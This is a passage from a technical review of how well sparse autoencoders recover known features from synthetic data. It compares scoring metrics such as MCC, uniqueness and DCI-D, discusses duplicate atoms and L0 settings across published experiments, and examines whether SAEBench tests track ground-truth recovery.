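Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, frequent clusters get a larger share of the atoms than of the data. They also had higher ground-truth MCCs. Song and colleagues divide a cluster's atom count, $D_i$, by its number of features to get a local redundancy factor. A cluster with a factor above 1 has more atoms than features and risks selection ambiguity, while one with a factor below 1 has too few atoms. Song and colleagues suggest that frequent clusters can be redundant even when the dictionary as a whole is far too small.

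Their own numbers don't reach that point. When the probabilities are proportional to $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, the formula gives the most frequent cluster about 38 of the 80 atoms for its 80 features, a redundancy factor of about 0.47. The rarest cluster gets between one and two atoms. In their most unequal data set, with probabilities proportional to $1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19$ and so on, the fitted $\beta$ is 1.256 and the top cluster gets about 61 atoms, which is still fewer than its number of features.

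The factor also can't exceed 1, because one-to-one matching assigns at most 80 atoms to a cluster of 80 features. If the SAE had learned three copies of a common feature, the algorithm would assign two of them to other features, possibly in other clusters, and the count wouldn't show the redundancy. Song and colleagues also checked which clusters make each atom's latent fire, and found a weaker preference for frequent clusters than the matching showed. The experiment therefore supports unequal allocation, but it can't show whether any feature has several atoms.

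Evidence for copies comes from SAEs trained on real activations. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared six existing types of SAE on two vision models and two language models. After excluding dead latents, they counted the atoms in each dictionary that belonged to groups in which every pair exceeded a cosine similarity threshold, and averaged the counts over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. L1 SAEs and Matching Pursuit SAEs had the most duplicates. On average, 94% of the L1 SAEs' atoms and 76% of the Matching Pursuit SAEs' atoms were neither dead nor duplicated, compared with 99% for TopK.

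The result for L1 SAEs fits the argument about the penalty. The result for Matching Pursuit needs another explanation, because once the algorithm has subtracted an atom's contribution, an exact copy of that atom has nothing left to fit on the same input. Near-copies can still be selected on different inputs, because the algorithm selects whichever one fits the current activation slightly better.

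Atoms with similar directions aren't always redundant. Choi and colleagues found one atom for beer bottles in an L1 SAE trained on the vision model CLIP. Five atoms in a dictionary learned by their own method each had a similarity above 0.7 to that atom, but only about 0.5 to one another. The five responded to narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. We would expect roughly these similarities if each atom combined the same general direction with an unrelated specific one, since $0.7^2\approx0.5$. On synthetic data with feature trees, such atoms would count as mixtures of parent and child. On a real model, nobody knows whether "beer" and "bubbles" have separate directions, so it's unclear whether the five atoms are correct features or mixtures.

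### Copies and agreement between runs

Copies can raise pairwise MCC as well as lower it. Suppose two runs each learn six copies of $d_1$. The first run also learns $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the second learns $d_3$ and $d_4$. Seven of the eight atoms in each run have an exact match in the other, so the pairwise MCC is 0.88. If we keep only one copy of each direction, two of the three atoms match and the score falls to 0.67. The ground-truth MCC of each run is 0.75. Song and colleagues describe pairwise MCC as a practical lower bound on ground-truth MCC, but in this example the pairwise MCC with copies is higher than the ground-truth MCC.

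Choi and colleagues observed this inflation in practice. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best latent values on each input. It also has a penalty on similar atoms that fire together. They compared dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with and without this penalty, using what they call decoder cosine similarity, which is pairwise MCC under another name. (Their own "MCC" is the correlation between the values of matched latents.)

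| Model | Version | Duplicated atoms | Pairwise MCC | Pairwise MCC after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Without penalty | 5,564 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | With penalty | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160m | Without penalty | 3,191 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160m | With penalty | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The dictionaries without the penalty looked more consistent only before Choi and colleagues removed duplicate atoms. After removal at a threshold of 0.6, they had no advantage on CLIP and were less consistent than the dictionaries with the penalty on Pythia. An even simpler version of the method reached a pairwise MCC of 0.84 on CLIP, although about three quarters of its atoms were duplicates.

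With stricter thresholds, Choi and colleagues removed fewer atoms, and the score moved back towards its original value. The most lenient threshold, a similarity of 0.6, corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so it could also remove atoms for related but different concepts. Part of the drop in the score may therefore come from discarding distinct atoms that both runs had learned. Chance is not a plausible explanation for pairs this similar, because random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have similarities much above 0.15.

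Penalising only atoms that fire together could miss duplicates that fire at different times. But the search for duplicates compared all atoms, regardless of when they fired, and found almost none left, which suggests that few such duplicates survived in these experiments.

Score inflation from duplicate atoms also complicates another result from Song and colleagues. They built a data set with 50,000 clusters and 400,000 features and trained SAEs with up to 10,000 atoms. Frequently firing latents matched better across runs than rare ones, especially in larger dictionaries. They attribute this to the larger number of atoms available for common clusters, which they say makes learning more stable. But if both runs had learned many copies of the same common features, those atoms would also match closely. The data again had 20 dimensions, where two random dictionaries of 10,000 atoms would have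 a similarity of roughly 0.75, so a fairly high similarity between runs doesn't prove that learning was stable.

### Scores that separate copies from mixtures

The nearest-match scores already distinguish the examples with four features. For four copies of $d_1$, the score that starts from the atoms is 1 because each atom lies along a feature, but the score that starts from the features is 0.25 because three features have no atom nearby. For the rotated pairs, both scores are 0.77. With two copies of each feature, both are 1, so they can't detect surplus copies.

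Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include a measure of copies in their benchmark, which they call uniqueness. For each atom $w_j$, they find the true feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity, $i^*(j)$. They then count the different features found in this way and divide by the number of atoms:

$$\text{uniqueness}=\frac{\big|\{\,i^*(j): j=1,\dots,L\,\}\big|}{L}.$$

Uniqueness is 0.25 for four copies of $d_1$ and 0.5 for two copies of each feature. It is 1 for the rotated pairs, because each atom is still closest to a different feature. Uniqueness therefore doesn't measure how close the atoms are to the features, and it can't replace MCC.

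Uniqueness can also be high by chance. If 4,096 random atoms on SynthSAEBench-16k were each equally likely to land nearest to any of the 16,384 features, uniqueness would be about 0.88. A uniqueness of 0.9 in an SAE this narrow is therefore barely better than random, while a value well below 0.88 would be good evidence of copies. With 16 random atoms and 16 features, the expected uniqueness is only 0.64. If an SAE has more atoms than there are features, uniqueness can't reach 1. With 160 atoms and 80 features, for example, it can be at most 0.5.

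The disentanglement part of DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018, approaches the problem through prediction. The experimenter trains a model to predict each true feature's strength from all the latents and records how important each latent is for each prediction. Let $P_{ji}$ be the share of latent $j$'s total importance that belongs to feature $i$. The latent's disentanglement is

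$$D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_{ji}\log_N P_{ji},$$

which is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one feature and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, is an average over latents, weighted by their total importance. Several latents can serve the same feature without any penalty.

To apply DCI-D to the three dictionaries, suppose that the four features vary independently and that each latent's value is the activation's exact component along its atom, with negative values allowed. In the dictionary with eight atoms, the two copies of a feature share its component. If a latent's importance is proportional to the size of its coefficient in a linear prediction, the scores are as follows.

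| Score | Four copies of $d_1$ | Two rotated pairs | Two copies of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Nearest match, from the atoms | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Nearest match, from the features | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Uniqueness | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DCI-D | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

DCI-D separates clean atoms from mixed ones here, but it gives a perfect score to an SAE that has lost three of four features. Joshi and colleagues report a similar failure in their overview, where DCI-D is at its maximum when an encoder drops nine of ten independent factors, but their detailed results show it declining as factors disappear.

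Joshi and colleagues also found that extra latents can inflate DCI-D. For an encoder whose latents were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The latents were as mixed as before, so the higher value is a false positive. But for distributed codes, DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 while MCC fell, so neither score works for both encoders.

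The logarithm in DCI-D also makes it penalize two-feature mixtures less as the number of features $N$ grows. A latent that is equally important for two features has a disentanglement of $1-\log_N 2$, which is 0.5 for four features but 0.93 for 16,384, because the score treats a mixture of two as nearly pure compared with a mixture of thousands. A dictionary made entirely of two-feature mixtures could therefore have a DCI-D of 0.93 on SynthSAEBench-16k.

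Another remedy is to match each feature with a group of latents. A score that compares directions must not allow arbitrary linear combinations of the group's atoms. The rotated atoms $w_1$ and $w_2$ can reproduce $d_1$ exactly, as $\cos 40^\circ\,w_1-\sin 40^\circ\,w_2$, so they would count as clean. Groups can be more useful for comparing firing, and Klotz and colleagues developed a procedure for this called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit.

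Klotz and colleagues compared SAE latents in vision models with concepts that people had labelled in images. Their procedure treats each latent as either firing or not firing on each image, and builds a group of latents for one concept at a time. The group fires whenever any of its members does. The procedure first picks the latent whose firings best match the images with the concept. It then removes the images this latent has covered and picks the latent that best matches the rest, continuing until another latent no longer improves the group's $F_1$. For choosing each latent, they recommend a variant of $F_1$ that puts more weight on precision, because the other members can make up for low recall.

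This procedure solves the case in which four latents share one feature equally. Each alone has an $F_1$ of 0.40. As the group grows to two, three and four latents, its $F_1$ rises to 0.67, 0.86 and 1. The procedure still reveals the missing features in the dictionary with four copies of $d_1$, because Klotz and colleagues average over concepts and the other three concepts have no suitable latent.

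Some concepts are split differently. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" that an SAE represents with one latent for stripes and one for bellies. A group that fires when either latent does would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies. Detecting a striped belly would require both latents to fire together, which their procedure doesn't test for.

Matching a concept to a group of latents also makes good matches more likely by chance, because a large dictionary has many narrow latents to combine. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents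 tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Moderate sizes gave the best compromise.

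## Which sparse autoencoders recover the true features

No type of SAE is best in every experiment. TopK does best when the SAE has one latent per true feature, and in two experiments its recovery was almost perfect. When the SAE has only a quarter as many latents as true features, the Matryoshka SAE has beaten four other types, in a comparison that didn't include TopK. How badly the other types fail also varies between experiments, partly because the experiments use such different data and scores.

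### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

The clearest recovery of true features comes from Song and colleagues' small toy experiment, where the SAE has the right width and the TopK version has the right $k$. The TopK SAE reached a ground-truth MCC of 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between an atom and its feature. A standard SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty, reached 0.63, no better than random atoms.

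Song and colleagues also trained SAEs from five random starting points and found that pairwise MCC rose along with ground-truth MCC and ended at a similar value. They think this supports the uniqueness theorem, since only the TopK SAE keeps exactly $k$ latents active.

The TopK SAE's lead may not come entirely from its fixed number of active latents. Half of the feature strengths in the synthetic data are negative, so a standard SAE would need two latents per feature and has only one. It can't reconstruct the data well even with a perfect dictionary. If the TopK SAE could use negative values, that explains part of its lead. Repeating the experiment with only positive strengths would separate the two explanations.

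### What a one-step encoder costs

An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one step. Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the latent values that minimise

$$\lVert a-W_{\text{dec}}f\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

The amortisation gap is what an SAE loses by using a fixed encoder instead of searching for the best sparse code for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder can't do this for every sparse combination of features. They also discuss earlier proofs that an encoder starting close to the true dictionary gets most randomly drawn combinations right.

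O'Neill and colleagues ran three experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions, including the one described earlier in which they supplied the true dictionary. The table shows how much an extra hidden layer or a search improved on the ordinary encoder.

| What the experimenters supplied | Extra hidden layer | Search for each activation |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths, as training targets | MCC of latents about 0.1 higher | Not applicable |
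| True dictionary | MCC of latents nearly 10% higher | Highest MCC of latents |
| Neither | Latents slightly better, dictionary about 10% better | Latents over 10% better, dictionary about 10% better |

The last row shows the usual situation for an SAE. For this row, O'Neill and colleagues used 2,048 activations, half of them for training, and repeated each run five times. Sparse coding did best, but its objective allows negative values, which gives it an advantage on these data unrelated to the encoder. Comparing the SAE's encoder with one that has a hidden layer is fairer because both end in the same kind of nonlinearity. Adding the hidden layer improved the dictionary by about a tenth, so a better encoder can lead to better atoms.

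The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where the experimenters supplied the true strengths. When some features were much more common than others and the methods had to learn everything themselves, MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank. In eight dimensions, a score of 0.5–0.6 is no better than a random dictionary's.

All these numbers come from basic implementations. A standard sparse coding solver did considerably better than the version O'Neill and colleagues wrote, on both the latents and the dictionary. They leave TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work, so the experiments don't show how large the gap is for these types, which researchers now prefer.

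### When too few latents can fire

An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong atoms if too few can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* isolates this problem by leaving out superposition. Its main toy model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom mixed in other features, and with an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixtures but many were correct.

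A small example with two features shows why a low L0 has this effect. The features are at right angles and each has strength 1. Both are present on 30% of inputs, only the first on 10%, only the second on 10%, and neither on the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input, and we ignore its offset. With the correct dictionary, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.30.

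Now turn the first atom by an angle $\theta$ towards the second feature and use it whenever the first feature is present. The error becomes

$$0.3\,(1-\sin 2\theta)+0.1\,\sin^2\theta ,$$

which is smallest at about 40 degrees, where it is only 0.05. The wrong dictionary reduces the error by a factor of six because one latent can now do most of the work of two. The second atom is still exact, so the MCC is a respectable 0.88.

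The same thing happened in the toy model with 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). The researchers also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training still mixed the correlated features.

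This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. Below the true L0, the mixed dictionary would score better than the correct one. Song and colleagues similarly observe that TopK SAEs keep reconstructing better as $k$ grows, although MCC is lower when $k$ is too small or too large.

An L0 that is too low also does more lasting damage than one that is too high. The researchers gradually changed L0 to the correct value of 11 during training. An SAE that started at 20 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong atoms. They attribute this to the mixed atoms forming a local minimum that training can't easily leave.

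They also found that the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms was lowest at the true L0 across five random seeds in the toy model, because atoms that mix in the same features become more similar to one another. Computing this similarity doesn't require the true features, so it can serve as a warning sign of mixing when they are unknown.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows the similarities between every atom and every feature, without averaging them into an MCC. This is more informative here because it shows which features are mixed into each atom and with which sign.

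### Five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs at each setting. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs control L0 only indirectly, so a controller adjusted their penalties during training until L0 reached the target. The results hardly differed between seeds, so chance in training can't explain the differences between types.

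The Matryoshka SAE had the highest MCC and $F_1$, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. Its $F_1$ peaked at about 0.88 and its MCC at 0.78, with the ceiling for MCC at roughly 0.87. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and $F_1$ scores. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between these two and performed similarly, with nearly identical $F_1$ at an L0 of 20 and 25.

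For every SAE type, a higher L0 improved recall, because latents missed fewer occurrences of their features, but it lowered precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider an L0 of 25 good for most types. This is below the true L0 of 34, but it suits a narrow SAE because only about 25 of the active features are among the 4,096 most common.

The Matryoshka SAE did worse at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to learn much. To revive them, the researchers developed an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents in each nested group on the error left by that group. This loss helped most at low L0, so part of the Matryoshka SAE's score comes from a training method designed for it.

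The sizes of the nested groups may also have suited the benchmark. The groups end at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, while the first three levels of the feature trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. The match isn't exact, because each group includes the smaller ones. The Matryoshka SAE kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, with two children per feature and six levels below the root. But there were still 128 trees, so a test with a very different number of roots would be more convincing.

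#### Supervised probes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the record of which features had fired. The probes had an average $F_1$ of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Their accuracy was 0.9998, but a probe that never fired would have an accuracy of about 0.994.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 reflects more than the quality of the SAE. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its $F_1$, but they counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. The SAE's latents may also correspond to features outside the 4,096 most common ones.

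A probe, much like a latent, takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a threshold. The probes detect these features almost perfectly, so this one step is enough to detect them. The amortisation gap may still affect how accurately a latent measures a feature's strength, but it can't be the main reason SAEs miss firings on this benchmark. The harder part for SAEs is finding suitable weights without labels.

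#### More superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, while keeping L0 at 25. The same features overlap more in fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, even though its MCC and $F_1$ fell. The other types of autoencoder explained less variance.

This is possible because atoms unrelated to the active features reduce the error more when the space has fewer dimensions. Suppose 4,096 atoms point in random directions. The atom that best fits what remains of an activation has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.22 in 256 dimensions and 0.09 in 1,536. Subtracting that atom's contribution removes a fraction of the remaining squared length equal to the square of the similarity, which is about 5% in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536. Matching Pursuit takes 25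 such steps and picks the best atom each time, so it can reduce the error considerably even with unrelated atoms.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but Matching Pursuit is exploiting accidental overlaps that also occur in new data, not memorising examples. Memorisation is implausible with 200 million training samples at the standard size and only about three million numbers in the dictionary.

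They suggest that this is why simple encoders are hard to beat despite the amortisation gap. The two findings are compatible because the SAEs differ in width relative to the number of features. In O'Neill and colleagues' toy setup, the dictionary has room for every feature, so a better search can find the active ones. On SynthSAEBench, three quarters of the features have no atom of their own. A better search then uses the existing atoms to approximate the missing features, and training adapts the atoms to do this.

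#### More variable strengths

In another test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's strength the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with average strengths still set between 4 and 5. MCC rose for every type of SAE and $F_1$ fell. They attribute the rise to large strengths making the directions stand out, and the fall to weak firings becoming hard to tell from the interference of other features.

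The feature trees suggest a second reason for the higher MCC. An SAE can replace a child's direction with a mixture of parent and child without loss only while the child is at most twice as strong as its parent. With a standard deviation of 10, a large share of the child's firings exceed that limit. The mixture can't reconstruct those firings without a negative latent value, so learning it instead of the child's direction now increases the reconstruction error.

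Part of the fall in $F_1$ may come from how the benchmark counts firings. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, so when the average strength is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 10, about a third of firings have a strength of zero. These still count as firings under the paper's definition, although they add nothing to the activation. Even a perfect detector would therefore have a recall of about 0.67 and an $F_1$ of 0.81.

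At high spreads, the L1 SAE had the highest MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Otherwise, the ranking changed little when they varied the strength of the correlations, the depth of the trees and how often the features fired.

### Failure with the right width and the right L0

A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent every feature, so Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE 3,200 latents for 3,200 features. They also set the target L0 to 20, the true value. The data had 100 dimensions, and features fired independently with strengths near 1. In one version of the data, all features were equally common, while in the other, their firing probabilities ranged from about 6% to about three in a million.

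The table gives the share of features whose nearest atom passed the researchers' similarity threshold of 0.8.

| Type of SAE | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three failing types still explained roughly 67% of the variance in the first version and 71% in the second. BatchTopK's 0.1% means it recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore achieve reconstruction that many researchers would regard as decent while recovering almost none of the true features, even when the experimenter has supplied the right width and L0.

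TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contain enough information to find the features, so the other SAEs' failure must come from how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is a little surprising because the number of active features varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK can adapt to this variation while TopK can't.

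TopK's 43% in the second version looks low because it counts rare features as much as common ones, and recovery was concentrated among the most common. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43%, these would account for about 99% of all firings, and each of the others would fire on fewer than one input in 1,000. By the same calculation, the 7–9% recovered by the other types would account for 50–59% of firings. So TopK mainly misses rare features, while the other types miss a large share of both features and firings.

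With a threshold of 0.8, one atom can still count as recovering two features. In these data, an atom halfway between two nearest-neighbour features has a similarity of about 0.82 with each. This can only raise the number of recovered features, so it doesn't weaken the finding that three types of autoencoder recovered very few.

#### A conflicting result on SynthSAEBench

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues run the same four types on SynthSAEBench and report the average nearest-match similarity instead of a count.

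| Type of SAE | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Similarity, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Similarity, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The Matryoshka SAE comes last here, but it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on the same benchmark. The most likely reason is the width of the SAEs. If the similarity is an average over all true features, as in the main experiment, these SAEs must have been much wider than the benchmark recommends, because 4,096 atoms could not produce TopK's 0.83. Even if each atom lay at the centre of four neighbouring features, the average would be only about 0.6.

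When an SAE has enough latents for every feature, the correct dictionary also reconstructs well, so the SAE doesn't need nested groups to avoid mixing features. The groups may even make recovery worse, because the smallest ones still have to reconstruct the whole activation with few latents. Training also differed, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used their new auxiliary loss for the Matryoshka SAE and adjusted JumpReLU to synthetic data. No experiment has changed only the width, so the explanation based on width is still a guess.

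Explained variance is also a better guide to recovery in this table than Korznikov and colleagues imply. At $k=20$, it ranks the four types in the same order as similarity does, and at $k=100$ only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are almost tied, swap places. A high explained variance doesn't prove recovery, since a value of 0.89 can come with a similarity of 0.49. But among SAEs of equal width and L0, the one that reconstructs better may also have better atoms, provided the SAEs aren't too narrow.

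Every type of sparse autoencoder did better with $k=100$ than with $k=20$, even though 20 is closer to the true L0 of 34. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

### Why some experiments look so much worse

The experiments differ in how many dimensions the data have relative to the number needed for recovery. O'Neill and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. By this result, the number of dimensions needed to recover $K$ active features out of $N$ grows in proportion to $K\ln(N/K)$. The constant of proportionality depends on the details, so the values in the table are useful only for comparing the data sets.

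| Data set | Features | Active on average | $K\ln(N/K)$ | Dimensions available | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, larger toy | 50 | 11 | 17 | 100 | 50 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 | 4,096 |

The data of Korznikov and colleagues are the most crowded by this measure. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical false reading along an inactive feature is about 0.45 times the strength of one feature, compared with 0.21 on SynthSAEBench. The ratio of features to dimensions resembles that of real SAEs, but language models have far more than 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlations between features probably would, but more dimensions would make it easier.

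Width has the opposite effect on the comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data is less crowded, but their SAEs have too few latents. This makes a perfect score unlikely, although most atoms are fairly close to a feature.

The different scores also make the contrast look larger than it is. If 8% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment were matched exactly by an atom and the rest were at the chance level of 0.36, the average nearest-match similarity would be 0.41, which looks much less alarming than 8%. Conversely, an SAE on SynthSAEBench whose atoms all had a similarity of 0.78 to their features would match the best MCC on the benchmark but would recover no features at a threshold of 0.8.

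## From synthetic data to language models

Nobody can calculate the ground-truth MCC of an SAE trained on a language model, because the true features are unknown. Some researchers instead compare separate training runs. Others use synthetic data to check the tests they apply to real models, or generate text whose concepts they know in advance.

### Agreement between training runs

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, with 16,384 latents each and three random seeds per type. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest pairwise MCC, and TopK reached about 0.80. Two random dictionaries of this size in Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.15, so chance explains little of the agreement. But Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type and kept the one with the highest pairwise MCC, so untuned TopK SAEs would probably score lower.

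Agreement also depends on how often a latent fires. The table shows matched pairs of atoms from two TopK runs.

| Firings per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest group contains less than 1% of the pairs, so the overall score reflects almost nothing about it. Similarities within that group have a standard deviation of 0.28, which suggests that some pairs match well and others hardly match. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who favour consistent features could overlook rare but important ones, such as those for low-resource languages.

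Matched latents also tend to get similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11. Each average comes from only 20 sampled pairs, but the difference is large. Latents with similar directions in two runs usually seem to represent the same concept.

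### When two runs share an error

Song and colleagues go further and treat pairwise MCC as a stand-in for ground-truth MCC. Their main evidence is that the two scores moved together in the toy experiment with 16 features in 8 dimensions. But only the TopK result supports this, because both scores for the standard SAE ended at chance level, which doesn't show that one measures the other.

The toy data also lack the correlations and hierarchies that would push separate runs towards the same error. SynthSAEBench-16k has both. David Chanin trained a decoder there on the true feature strengths, and its ground-truth MCC was about 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees between atom and feature. Fitting such a decoder is a linear regression with a single best solution, so two fully trained copies would share this error and have a pairwise MCC of 1.

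Actual SAEs also have to learn an encoder, which makes separate runs differ more. But narrow SAEs have the same incentive to mix features in every run. By the earlier formula, two atoms match each other at $s^2+(1-s^2)\,c$, where $s$ is their similarity to the true feature and $c$ is the similarity of their errors. A match of 0.80 requires $s$ to be 0.89 if the errors are unrelated, 0.77 if $c=0.5$, and only 0.58 if $c=0.7$. We can't determine which of these values of $s$ is correct from the pairwise score. Similar descriptions don't identify the correct value either, because two runs that both learned the tilted "golden retriever" atom from the first section would both get the description "golden retriever".

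Song and colleagues became more cautious about this. In *Position*, they argued that TopK training directly optimises for the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. By 2026, they described a high pairwise MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate consistency, without a formal guarantee. *Position* also answers sceptics who regard SAE features as one useful decomposition among many, arguing that a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if it is stable. That is a good reason to report pairwise MCC, but it applies equally whether or not the stable features are the true ones.

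Another reason for doubt is that the rankings differ. BatchTopK had a higher pairwise MCC than the Matryoshka SAE on Pythia-160m, but the Matryoshka SAE had the higher ground-truth MCC on SynthSAEBench-16k. Differences in training might explain this. If they don't, either pairwise MCC doesn't rank types of SAE by how well they recover features, or the synthetic ranking doesn't carry over to Pythia.

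### Using true scores to check practical benchmarks

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes sparse probing and automatic descriptions, to compare SAEs trained on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rebuilt three of these tests on SynthSAEBench-16k and checked whether SAEs that scored better against the known features also did better on them.

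Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. The other two tests remove concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data to detect a profession, for example on texts in which all the doctors are men. The experimenter switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter switches off the $N$ latents that matter most for detecting one profession, then measures how much more this harms that profession's classifier than the classifiers for others.

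In the synthetic versions, features replace professions and genders. For instance, four siblings in a feature tree replace four professions. Chanin also made probing tasks from logical combinations of features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to "capital L or lowercase l" inside a model. As a negative control, he included features outside the 4,096 most common, assuming that an SAE with 4,096 latents would not represent them.

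He trained 35 SAEs (five types at seven levels of L0) and ranked them by each test and by their true scores. The table gives the rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. "Mixed combinations" are tasks that combine a common feature with one outside the top 4,096.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with ground-truth MCC | Correlation with $F_1$ |
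|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing correlates best with MCC, but part of that correlation may come from L0. MCC tended to rise or level off as L0 increased, and latents that fire too often don't hurt a probe, since it learns its own threshold. A comparison at a fixed L0 would be more convincing. Sparse probing accuracy also saturates. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

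SCR has more serious problems. Chanin built a perfect SAE, which he calls an oracle, from the first 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of ten removed latents. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse, possibly because removing so many latents removes much more than the unwanted concept. In a clean dictionary, the wanted concept may depend on a single latent, so losing that latent does more damage.

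TPP at its standard setting of ten did not correlate with MCC. The correlation was higher (0.42) when the tasks used features the SAEs weren't supposed to represent, which suggests that TPP responds to mixing between features.

#### Shuffled atoms

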